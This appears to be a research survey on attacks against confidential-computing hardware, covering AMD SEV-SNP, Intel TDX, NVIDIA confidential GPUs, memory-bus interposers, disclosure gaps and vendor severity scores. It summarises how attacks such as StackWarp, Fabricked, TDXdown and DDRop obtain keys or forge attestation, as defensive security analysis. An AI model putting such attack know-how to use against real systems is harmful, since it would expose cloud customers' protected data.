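Two of the entries concern the encryption itself. SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the encrypted memory can tell when a value recurs. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) extends this attack with SEV-SNP's commands for moving pages, which re-encrypt the data predictably at each new address. Zhang and colleagues say that the hardware still does not mitigate these attacks but that software in the guest can defend against them. Shen and Qin note that processors after Milan added ciphertext hiding.

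CacheWarp, StackWarp and two interrupt attacks from 2024 tamper with the guest while it runs. CacheWarp discards data that the guest has written but that has not yet reached main memory, so the guest continues with old values. The interrupt attacks, reported in SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, exploit the guest operating system's response to unexpected interrupts. Because they depend on guest software, they are borderline cases of hardware vulnerability. StackWarp shifts the stack pointer, the register that tracks a program's place in its working memory, while the guest is running. SEV-ES encrypts this register only when the guest stops, so it does not prevent the change.

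RMPocalypse and Fabricked attack the reverse map table before it can protect itself. In RMPocalypse, the processor's main cores write to the table while the secure processor is still building it. According to the researchers' summary, a single 8-byte overwrite compromises the whole table. Fabricked misdirects the secure processor's writes so that the table never receives its secure starting values. Both attacks let the host alter protected memory again, which SEV-SNP was built to prevent.

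The SGX breaks mostly leaked data, whereas most of the breaks in AMD's table let the host change something. That contrast weakened in November 2026 with *SKYFALL*, a transient-execution attack that recovers the state of SEV-SNP guests by sampling leftover data from the cache. It belongs to the same broad family as the MDS attacks that affected SGX in 2019.

New attacks on the set-up stage have also kept appearing. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, May 2026) and *Mior* (XCA, 2026) both attack the Infinity Fabric, the on-chip network that the earlier Fabricked attack misconfigured. Mior makes the secure processor read from and write to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. According to *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026), it lets a host change a guest's memory and forge attestation reports.

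Some of this concentration is due to what researchers were able to examine. AMD published parts of the secure processor's firmware in August 2023 (Dohrmann 2024, *All Your Secrets Belong To Us*), and Schlüter and Shinde used that source code to work out how the secure processor builds the table. For Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues say they also considered Intel's equivalent, but its checks were proprietary and undocumented, so they chose AMD's, which they could analyse. The same small group at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, Fabricked and BreakFAST. AMD's count for 2025 and 2026 would probably be lower if it had kept its firmware closed, though the flaws would still have existed.

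### Flaws carried across processor designs

StackWarp is a long-standing flaw in AMD's cores. Each core has a stack engine, which speeds up changes to the stack pointer, and an undocumented setting switches it on or off. With hyper-threading on, changing the setting from one thread of a core can disturb the other thread. Zhang and colleagues tested eight processors, from a Zen 1 laptop chip to a Zen 5 desktop chip, and found the flaw in all of them. By 2025, when they reported it, it had therefore persisted through every redesign since 2017. Downfall went unpublished for about as long in Intel's chips.

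Like ÆPIC Leak, the fault is useful only to an administrator, so it became a vulnerability only when AMD promised to protect guests from the administrator. This is why Zhang and colleagues mark a Rome server processor as exploitable, while AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists Naples and Rome as "not affected". Neither chip supports SEV-SNP, and AMD had argued in its CacheWarp advisory that SEV and SEV-ES are not designed to protect the integrity of a guest's memory.

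It is harder to tell which generations Fabricked affects, because its discoverers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and decided against trying modified firmware on rented cloud machines because it could have disabled the machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but its table lists firmware fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. AMD does not explain the difference. Most likely all three needed the fix, since the advisory gives a minimum firmware version that attestation should show for each, but nobody has published a demonstration on Zen 3 or Zen 4.

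The two flaws carried over between generations in different parts of the system. StackWarp is in the core. AMD attributes Fabricked to a missing check in the secure processor's firmware, and Schlüter and colleagues identify a second cause in how the chip routes the secure processor's memory requests. They could not tell whether correcting the routing would require a new processor generation. RMPocalypse is firmer evidence that flaws in the set-up stage persist across designs, because Schlüter and Shinde confirmed it by experiment on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. A microcode-signing flaw, which AMD rates at 7.2 out of 10 for severity, goes back further, to Naples.

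CacheWarp is the exception in this group because it affected SEV-SNP on Zen 3, but AMD found no effect on Zen 4. Zen 4 server processors had already been on sale for a year when the attack became public, so AMD probably removed the flaw through other changes, not in response to the research.

### Private reports and severity ratings

The time between private report and public disclosure is known for four of the recent attacks. AMD assigned the scores in the table using version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale from 0 to 10.

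| Attack | Reported to AMD | Public | Gap | AMD's score | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | 3 February 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 252 days | 5.9 | Forged attestation, debug access, injected code |
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 297 days | 4.6 | Private key, root access, control of the guest's kernel |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 14 April 2026 | about 8 months | 5.9 | Reading and writing all guest memory, forged attestation |
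| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 228 days | 8.5 | Possible code execution on the secure processor (AMD's description) |

The gaps are similar to the 247 days for Intel's ÆPIC Leak. AMD used the time to distribute fixes, releasing the first StackWarp fix on 30 June 2025, more than six months before disclosure, and the Fabricked fixes for its main server lines between 26 November and 15 December 2025. A cloud provider that installed updates promptly was therefore protected before the attacks became public. Its customers had less information, because AMD did not add the attestation values that identify a machine repaired against StackWarp to its advisory until 27 February 2026, six weeks after disclosure.

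The scores are low for attacks that the researchers say fully break SEV-SNP. AMD scored StackWarp 3.2, or "low", on the older version of CVSS. Yet Zhang and colleagues used it to recover a 2,048-bit private key from a single faulty signature. They also got past a server's password check in seven of ten attempts, gained administrator rights in 16 of 20, and took over the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system, in ten of ten.

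CVSS partly explains the difference. It lowers the score of any flaw that requires administrator rights, on the assumption that such an attacker could already do most of the damage. That discount makes little sense for a product meant to keep the administrator out. It can't be the whole explanation, because AMD's May 2026 bulletin gives BreakFAST 8.5 even though it lists that attack, too, as requiring high privileges and rates it as more complex than StackWarp or Fabricked.

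The larger difference is in the harm AMD records. It lists high harm to both confidentiality and integrity for BreakFAST, high harm to integrity and none to confidentiality for Fabricked, and only low harm to integrity for StackWarp. These entries describe the immediate fault, such as a misdirected write or a shifted register, while the researchers also describe its consequences. A host that can alter a guest's management data can switch on debug mode and then read all of the guest's memory, so an integrity flaw of this kind also compromises confidentiality. Schlüter and colleagues did this in 1,006 trials, which took under two milliseconds on average.

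AMD also describes the reliability of the attacks more cautiously than the researchers do. It calls RMPocalypse a race condition, a flaw that depends on the order of events, and says that it could "potentially" compromise the integrity of a guest's memory. The researchers report a 100 per cent success rate, according to The Hacker News (2025).

AMD does not give physical attacks a score of this kind. In 2025, researchers read SEV-SNP data from the wiring between processor and memory. AMD declared the method out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and offered no fix. A customer who relied only on AMD's scores would rank StackWarp as a minor flaw and would find no score for the memory-bus attack.

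## Intel TDX and NVIDIA confidential GPUs

Intel designed Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) after researchers had spent years breaking SGX, and NVIDIA added confidential computing to its graphics processors (GPUs) at about the time TDX came out. Both companies could learn from earlier attacks before releasing these products. If that helped, the first breaks should have taken longer to appear than for older products, or been of a different kind.

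AMD's SEV-SNP relies heavily on a separate secure processor, whereas Intel's TDX relies on the TDX module, a program that runs on the main processor in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor must call the module to create, run or move a protected virtual machine. Much of TDX's trusted computing base is therefore ordinary software, which Intel can update without replacing the chip.

### Limited and general release

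Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeon server processors in January 2023, but only selected cloud companies offered TDX on them, using custom versions of the chips that Intel did not sell on the open market. TDX became available to all server makers and cloud companies with the fifth generation (Intel, 2023), which launched on 14 December 2023 according to AIwire's *Intel Introduces 5th Gen Xeon Processors* (2023). The delays below are measured from December 2023, and counting from January 2023 would add 11 months to each.

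### Google's review before release

Google wanted to offer TDX to its cloud customers and first had its own engineers look for flaws. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen et al., 2023) describes their nine months of work in 2022, done with Intel's cooperation. The team read the pre-release source code of TDX 1.0, considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security flaws (Google Project Zero, 2023). Intel fixed nine of them in the code and dealt with the tenth by changing its instructions to BIOS developers. Because of the review, Intel also made five changes as extra precautions.

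The worst of the 10 flaws that Google's review found in TDX scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A signed start-up program that sets up TDX mishandled interrupts as it returned control to ordinary software. Untrusted code could have run with the program's privileges and compromised every protected virtual machine on the server. Intel corrected all 10 flaws before the production release of the fourth-generation chips, whereas Google's review of SEV-SNP came after that product's release. The TDX flaws never received public identifiers, so a count of published TDX vulnerabilities leaves them out.

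The reviewers also checked TDX against the attacks that had broken SGX. The new chips have hardware fixes for Foreshadow and the MDS attacks, and the TDX module checks for these fixes when it starts. ÆPIC Leak used an old way of reaching the interrupt controller that the BIOS must now block. Intel had disabled the voltage controls that Plundervolt used, and the module will not start unless the processor masks the power readings that Platypus relied on.

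The team had no TDX machine to test and saw neither the microcode nor the source code of MCHECK, an encrypted Intel program that verifies a server's memory configuration at start-up. It also did not examine the SGX enclave that signs TDX's attestations. Because TDX still depends on SGX for that signature, a stolen SGX attestation key can endanger TDX customers too.

Two of the reviewers' warnings proved important later. The first was that the host could block and restore a guest's memory pages to see which ones it used, much as with SGX. The second was that Intel's engineers, who had placed by hand the barriers that stop the module from leaking data through discarded instructions, might have missed some spots. The reviewers found no such gap and thought an exploitable one unlikely.

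### Later reviews of version 1.5

Version 1.5 of the TDX module let cloud companies move a protected virtual machine to another server while it was running (live migration). It also let a protected virtual machine contain smaller ones. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports 34,862 lines of code added since version 1.0. Migration is difficult to secure because the untrusted host carries the encrypted memory and settings from one machine to the other.

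Microsoft researchers examined TDX 1.5 with Intel for four months, including a final two weeks on site. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 lines of attack, six confirmed vulnerabilities and 15 further recommendations. Four of the vulnerabilities were in live migration. Three of the six let an attacker defeat TDX's main purpose, either by forging attestation data or by taking over the TDX module.

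In one forgery, a malicious host could migrate its own virtual machine and replace the machine's recorded identity with that of a customer's machine during the migration. The module would then report the false identity as genuine, and the customer's server would send secrets to the attacker's machine. The team ran its tests on an emulator, a program that imitates TDX hardware.

Google reviewed TDX again in the second and third quarters of 2025, this time with a real TDX server and with its Gemini language model for analysis. Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities in the module then in production. The most serious let a malicious host turn on debug mode in a virtual machine while importing it. Debug mode exposes a guest's memory, as it does on SEV-SNP. The team's exploit obtained the key that protected the migration. In 2023 Aktas and colleagues had looked for ways to reach an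 ordinary guest's debug functions and found none, but version 1.0 did not have the import route.

The other four vulnerabilities leaked the module's memory. Three were speculative out-of-bounds reads, which the hand-placed barriers were supposed to prevent. Intel scored the four flaws at only 4.1 to 4.4, although the module's protected memory can include guests' saved register contents.

| Review | Version | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Further findings or changes | Highest score |
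|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 1.0, before release | 10 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Microsoft and Intel, 2024 | 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 7.9 |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | 1.5, in production | 5 | 35 | 7.9 |

CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature* reports 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

The reviews had different scopes and tools, so the falling number of vulnerabilities doesn't prove that TDX was getting safer. Google found the debug flaw in the same migration feature that Microsoft had already searched. None of the three reviews covered MCHECK's source code. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported several more flaws in TDX firmware, which could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. Google had already fixed its servers, and the bulletin links to six Intel advisories but no published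 demonstration.

Intel (2026) claims in its platform security report that AMD reported 77 per cent more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. Intel is comparing itself with its main competitor, and the period ends just before Intel disclosed the five flaws from Google's second review. It also excludes AMD's 2026 disclosures.

### The defence against single-stepping

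Single-stepping uses interrupts to pause an SGX enclave after each instruction, which makes other side channels much more precise. Wilke showed in his dissertation that it also works against SEV-SNP.

Intel built TDX with a defence against single-stepping. The TDX module sits between the guest and the hypervisor, so it can check for interrupts that arrive suspiciously fast. When it detects them, it lets the guest run a small random number of further instructions before handing control to the host. *SEV-Step* (2023) describes this approach as more principled than Intel's later fix for SGX, and notes that SEV has no trusted layer between host and guest.

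Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, got past both parts of the defence. A host that changed the processor's clock frequency could single-step a guest without triggering the detector. If the detector did respond, a cache leak revealed exactly how many extra instructions the guest had run, so randomising that number no longer hid anything. The researchers used these methods to reconstruct ECDSA keys, a common type of signing key.

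In *TDXDown* (2024), Intel accepts that the first method violates the purpose of the defence, but describes the defence as an extra layer that makes flaws in guest software harder to exploit. Intel fixed the flaw behind that method and recommended TDX module version 1.5.06 or later, according to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*. It left protection against the second method to application developers.

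Version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) presented new ones. It also showed that the host could time a cache-clearing instruction on any part of a guest's memory and learn whether the guest had recently used that memory. This leak alone was enough to recover a full encryption key from 8,986 encryptions by a program that used lookup tables. Combined with single-stepping, it exposed the secrets behind one-time login codes in a single run. Google's 2023 review had already warned that a host could carry out this type of cache attack.

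SGX has no module to watch for interrupts, so Intel and academic researchers developed AEX-Notify (2022), which lets the enclave respond to them itself. After an interrupt, the enclave runs a short routine that loads its next instruction and the data it needs into the cache. That instruction then finishes too quickly for the attacker's timer to reliably interrupt the enclave right after it. *Obelix* (2025) points out that not all older processors receive AEX-Notify.

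In October 2025, *AEX-NStep* showed that AEX-Notify's guarantee fails when hyper-threading is on. The researchers extracted an ECDSA key from an enclave that used the defence. Changing the clock frequency doesn't work against AEX-Notify, because it has no detector. The new attack is probabilistic instead, and doesn't need an exact count of instructions.

AEX-Notify lasted about three years, while TDX's original defence lasted ten months after general release and the revised one less than a year. These figures partly reflect how much attention researchers gave each defence. *Obelix*, published a month before *AEX-NStep*, observes that researchers had not yet examined AEX-Notify thoroughly. None of these results is a break as defined earlier, because the attacker still needs a program whose behaviour depends on its secrets, but they do make ordinary coding mistakes more dangerous.

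Researchers have found other side channels in TDX. An Intel researcher co-wrote *Exploring side-channels in Intel Trust Domain Extensions* (Mandal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025). *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites a timing attack on TDX and a study of remote power measurements that covers both SGX and TDX. Intel's masking of the processor's power meter may not be enough to prevent power attacks, because the server's owner can measure power use separately through its management controller, as the 2023 review noted.

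### Reading language-model prompts

TDXRay, published in 2026 by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, recovers the prompts that users send to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. The model's memory stays encrypted during the attack. The leak comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the short pieces a language model processes. It looks up each piece in a table, so the memory locations it accesses depend on the text.

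*OTRO* (2026) describes an attacker who blocks and restores pages to see which ones the tokenizer uses, a method Google's reviewers had described in 2023. A cache side channel then narrows each access to 64 bytes. Beforehand, the attacker sends its own prompts to learn where the tokenizer's table entries are. The entries stay in place until the program restarts, so the attacker can prepare once and read many later prompts. The reconstructed text was more than 90 per cent similar to the original across several families of models.

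The attack counts as leakage that depends on the protected program rather than as a break. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) takes much the same position, saying that the attack relies on secret-dependent memory accesses, which developers can prevent in their software. The distinction would matter little to a customer who bought TDX to keep prompts from a cloud company. The attacked guest was unmodified, and its operators had made no unusual mistake. Developers have had constant-time cryptography for years, but *OTRO* was still testing in 2026 whether an equivalent was practical for tokenizers.

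### When TDX first broke

| Public | Result | Months after general release | Counts as a break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Heckler: the host alters a guest by sending interrupts | 4 | Borderline, fixed in guest software |
| August 2024 | Review by Microsoft and Intel: forged attestation | 8 | No, tested on an emulator |
| October 2024 | TDXdown | 10 | No, depends on the program |
| August 2025 | TDXploit | 20 | No, depends on the program |
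| October 2025 | TEE.fail: attestation keys extracted by physical attack | 22 | Yes, if physical attacks count |
| February 2026 | Google's second review: debug mode switched on | 26 | Yes |
| April 2026 | TDXRay | 28 | No, depends on the program |

*Heckler* (2024) is the earliest candidate. The attack sends an interrupt that the guest's operating system treats as a request from one of its own programs, and the response changes the guest's state. According to the researchers' website, Ahoi Attacks, Linux patches stopped the attack on TDX by checking whether an interrupt came from outside. Counting it would give a delay of four months, but it is a borderline case for the same reason as on SEV-SNP.

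If physical attacks are excluded, as in the AMD comparison, the first clear break of TDX came after 26 months, compared with 32 for SEV-SNP and at most 11 for the original SEV. There is a stronger case for counting TEE.fail than for counting the 2021 physical attack on AMD's Milan chips. According to Aktas and colleagues, Intel said in a white paper that TDX 1.0 would withstand some physical attacks, including the capture of memory contents, though not the replay of old data. Counting TEE.fail shortens the delay to 22 months.

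TDX's first software break did differ in form from SGX's early ones, which mostly leaked data from shared parts of the processor. Intel had removed those known leaks from TDX. The debug flaw was a logical error in new firmware, found by a cloud company that had the source code. It affected only virtual machines whose owners allowed migration. Intel distributed the fix between September and December 2025, before Google published the flaw in February 2026. Swidowski and colleagues advised that, until the fix was fully in place, customers use attestation to confirm that migration was off.

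### What the GPU protects and what it leaves to the CPU

NVIDIA announced the H100, the first GPU of its Hopper design, in March 2022. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that TEEs were extended to GPUs in 2023 and that Hopper was the first GPU family to support them. In March 2024 NVIDIA announced the next design, Blackwell, which includes the B100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode in production in September 2025, and no cloud company offered it on the B100.

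An H100 in confidential mode starts only verified firmware and can sign a statement about its state. Programs, commands and data travel encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU can detect tampering with them. Developers do not have to change existing GPU programs. But the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU chip, or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Several H100s working together therefore have to exchange data securely through the host. The B100 encrypts both its memory and NVLink.

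The GPU does not protect the virtual machine that controls it. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the host must have a CPU with its own TEE, such as SEV-SNP or TDX. A customer's data and results pass through the CPU's protected memory on their way to and from the GPU. Anyone who can read that memory can read them without attacking the GPU.

TEE.fail showed that an attacker can also forge the CPU's signed statement. A customer who rents a protected GPU relies on two such statements, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. In October 2025, researchers used a device on the memory wiring to extract attestation keys from Intel servers. With such a key, an attacker can run an ordinary virtual machine and sign a statement that TDX is protecting it. The GPU's statement may be genuine, but the encrypted connection ends in a virtual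 machine that the attacker can read. The researchers used this method to pass off unprotected GPU workloads as protected.

The attack involved no flaw in the GPU, and a GPU firmware update could not make the CPU's signature trustworthy again. Software attacks on the CPU are also a danger, because a confidential GPU is at most as trustworthy as the CPU it depends on. RMPocalypse and Fabricked can both forge attestations on AMD servers, which the H100 supports as hosts.

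### The GPU's short record

Outsiders know much less about how well the GPU's own protection works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, had to start by reconstructing the design. NVIDIA has published its kernel driver modules and the nvTrust tools, but most of the remaining parts are inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. NVIDIA's high-level descriptions also leave many details undefined. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

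A short list of published attacks on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs would be weak evidence that their protection is sound. NVIDIA's closed design makes that protection harder to study than AMD's, which became easier to study through published firmware. Few cloud companies offer the GPUs in confidential mode, and a researcher can show that a GPU workload is exposed by using an existing attack on the CPU instead of finding a new one on the GPU.

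The record is also short. Skylake's SGX went three years before its first break, and confidential GPUs only reached their third year in 2026.

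## Attacks on the memory bus, 2024 to 2026

Researchers published five attacks on server memory between December 2024 and September 2026. Four used a memory-bus interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. One of these four, TEE.fail, took attestation keys from Intel servers in October 2025. The fifth attack, BadRAM, tampered with the memory module itself.

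All five attacks exploit the fact that Intel's and AMD's server products lack a protection that Intel's consumer chips had. In this respect, Intel's newer TEEs are weaker than the one it dropped from PCs.

### What server chips gave up

Memory modules sit outside the processor, so a TEE encrypts whatever it stores there. Encryption hides the data, but a program also needs freshness, the guarantee that the data it reads back is the latest version it wrote. Without it, a program that has cancelled a user's access could read back an older record in which the access is still valid.

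Client SGX, the version in desktops and laptops, provided freshness. The processor kept a counter for each small block of enclave memory, raised it at every write and mixed it into the encryption. If someone restored an old block, the counter no longer matched and the check failed. The counter also made the same data encrypt differently at each write. But the counters took up space, needed protection of their own and added work to memory accesses. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel changed the encryption for servers to raise the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

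Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP have no such counters. The two lines below show the difference, where K is the encryption key, a the physical memory address, n the counter and D the data.

- Client SGX: ciphertext = E(K, a, n, D)
- Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP: ciphertext = E(K, a, D)

Encryption without a nonce is called deterministic, and it made the ciphertext side channels on SEV-SNP possible. An attacker who can observe the encrypted memory can recognise a value that has only a few possibilities. If the attacker can also keep an old ciphertext in place, or put it back, the processor will accept it because it still decrypts correctly.

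Client SGX sent memory addresses over the bus unencrypted. In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the bus could see from these addresses which parts of memory an enclave used. What that reveals depends on the program, so it does not count as a break here.

### The five attacks

| Attack | Public | Memory | Products | What the attacker obtained | Stated equipment cost |
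|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 10 December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP | Power to corrupt a guest's memory or restore old contents | $10 |
| Battering RAM | End of September 2025 | DDR4 | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | $50 |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | DDR4 | Server SGX | Attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | DDR5 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
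| DDRop | 14 September 2026 | DDR5 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Control of protected TDX machines and forged attestation; less on SEV-SNP | $159 |

BadRAM makes a memory module appear larger than it is, which lets the host reach protected memory through a second address that the processor does not guard. *When Memory Lies*, a talk by BadRAM's discoverers, explains that scalable TEEs need strict access control to make up for their weaker encryption, and BadRAM bypassed that control on SEV-SNP. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists an attacker with operating-system privileges but no physical access, on machines whose memory modules leave their settings unlocked.

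This may be why AMD treated BadRAM differently from a purely physical attack. AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 5.3 and issued a firmware fix for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, which was ready on 1 October 2024, ten weeks before disclosure. The firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts and records the result in the attestation report, so a customer can refuse a machine that has not passed. Intel's server products already had a similar check, according to *Rogue Memory*, a page about the BadRAM research.

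Battering RAM defeated these start-up checks with an interposer that behaves like ordinary memory while the server starts and creates the duplicate addresses only afterwards. Intel acknowledges that the method gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX and could expose attestation keys. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks SEV-SNP and that the interposer costs $50. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped discover both attacks, said that the software fixes after BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

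WireTap reads traffic on the memory bus without changing anything in memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract an SGX attestation key, using what SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes as second-hand electronics. This took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain. With a forged attestation, the team joined the test network of Secret Network, the blockchain that van Schaik and colleagues had attacked through ÆPIC Leak in 2022, and received the seed on which its privacy depends. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as calling their attack and Battering RAM "two sides of the same coin", since WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

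TEE.fail extended the listening method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, and so to TDX. The researchers extracted the key of the Intel enclave that certifies the signing keys for both SGX and TDX, on a machine with the status UpToDate, the best that Intel's service gives. According to the forum post, the extraction took about 15 minutes, and one forged TDX report passed verification even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

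Chuang and colleagues also read a private key directly out of Secret Network's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. This attack did not require a stolen attestation key, so securing Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented it.

On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers recovered signing keys from a virtual machine running the constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. AMD's ciphertext hiding was switched on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, not a device attached to the memory bus. As with the earlier ciphertext side channels, whether the attack works depends on the program, but following the usual advice to use constant-time code would not have protected these keys.

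DDRop (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. In 2023, *CacheWarp* had already returned the data of SEV-SNP guests to an earlier state, using software alone. On TDX, DDRop lets an attacker's virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory. In TDX's default mode, the researchers used it to switch another customer's machine into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success at each attempt. They copied the machine's memory in plain text and then restored the original data, which left the machine's attestation status unchanged. Google's second TDX review and the Fabricked attack on SEV-SNP had reached debug mode in other ways.

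The researchers also overwrote the recorded identity of a virtual machine they controlled, so that a backdoored machine passed attestation as a trusted one. This also worked in TDX's stronger, optional mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system; earlier interposers had only read data from such systems. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

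### How long DDR5 held

DDR5 seemed likely to make interposers harder to build. It is faster than DDR4, and its redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's duplicate-address method impractical. *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4. Neither attack reached TDX, which runs only on later servers with DDR5.

TEE.fail became public 28 days after WireTap. The two papers share most of their authors, who probably worked on both at once, so the gap is a poor measure of how hard it was to move from DDR4 to DDR5. The time since the hardware went on sale is a better one. Intel launched its first DDR5 Xeons in January 2023, and no interposer attack on them appeared for 33 months. DDRop, the first attack to alter DDR5 traffic, appeared nearly a year after Battering RAM did the same on DDR4. DDR5 did not prevent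 BadRAM, which works on the module and needs no device on the bus.

Before 2025, researchers put the cost of equipment for attacks of this type at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated, and built their equipment from used parts for less than $1,000. The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. That is about three times the cost of Battering RAM on DDR4, so DDR5 made active attacks more expensive, but the device still costs very little compared with a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the board designs and firmware, so later users don't have to pay for development.

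DDRop is also harder to notice. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, and an administrator might detect the slowdown. The DDRop interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and can be installed in minutes.

### An old omission

These attacks rely on weaknesses that were public when the products came out, but there was no cheap way to exploit them then. Intel says it described the limits of its server encryption in a 2021 paper, *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-socket Platforms*, and AMD points to a table of excluded attacks in its 2020 SEV-SNP paper. Attacks such as Downfall, by contrast, exposed leaks that had gone unpublished for years.

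The delay before the first break therefore depended mostly on when researchers built the equipment. Intel's DDR4 servers with SGX dated from 2021, and researchers broke them in 2025. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks and the $170,000 estimate probably discouraged earlier work. Once two teams had cheap equipment, they published several attacks in quick succession. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team published WireTap and TEE.fail, while KU Leuven and its partners published BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop.

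Counting these attacks as five separate flaws would exaggerate the decline of server TEEs, because four of them exploit a single design decision, the removal of the counter. BadRAM depends on the same decision but also relied on the lack of a start-up check, a gap that was specific to AMD and that AMD could fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

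The flaw still matters because later generations kept it. Each new Xeon with TDX and each EPYC chip from Zen 3 to Zen 5 encrypts memory deterministically. AMD's ciphertext hiding and Intel's optional integrity mode, described below, reduce what an attacker can do, but neither restores freshness. When Intel moved SGX from client to server chips, it deliberately accepted weaker protection in order to cover far more memory.

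### Whether the owner counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD say that these attacks fall outside their threat models. Intel says that its server encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no integrity or replay protection. It did not plan to issue a public vulnerability identifier for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its position did not change after TEE.fail. AMD planned no mitigations for TEE.fail.

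Intel's position is consistent on DDRop but harder to defend on TEE.fail. The white paper on TDX 1.0 excluded the replay of old data, which DDRop does, but not the capture of memory contents. TEE.fail only captured data passing over the memory bus, although it did so continuously on a running machine, which goes well beyond copying the contents of memory once.

AMD has also not applied its exclusion of physical attacks uniformly. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD says that an attack needing physical access was outside the SEV-SNP threat model but that it would still provide fixes as an extra precaution. Whether AMD fixes a flaw seems to depend on whether firmware can fix it.

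Critics reply that excluding physical attacks leaves out the attacker customers most need protection from, the cloud provider, which has physical access to every server it owns. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs one brief visit to install the device, and the rest of the attack runs in software. They list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways to get that access.

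In the forum post, an employee of Ritual, a company building on TEEs, argues that this understates how well large data centres protect their machines. Google's have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Installing an interposer there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. He considers a legal order more likely, because a government can demand data from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer. An attacker with an interposer also needs control of the server's software, so a technician acting alone could not carry out most of these attacks.

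Those arguments are reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company, but they do not cover the theft of attestation keys, since a thief can buy a server and extract its key at home. Attestation contains no evidence of where a machine is. The forum post gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on their own server and produce a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google.

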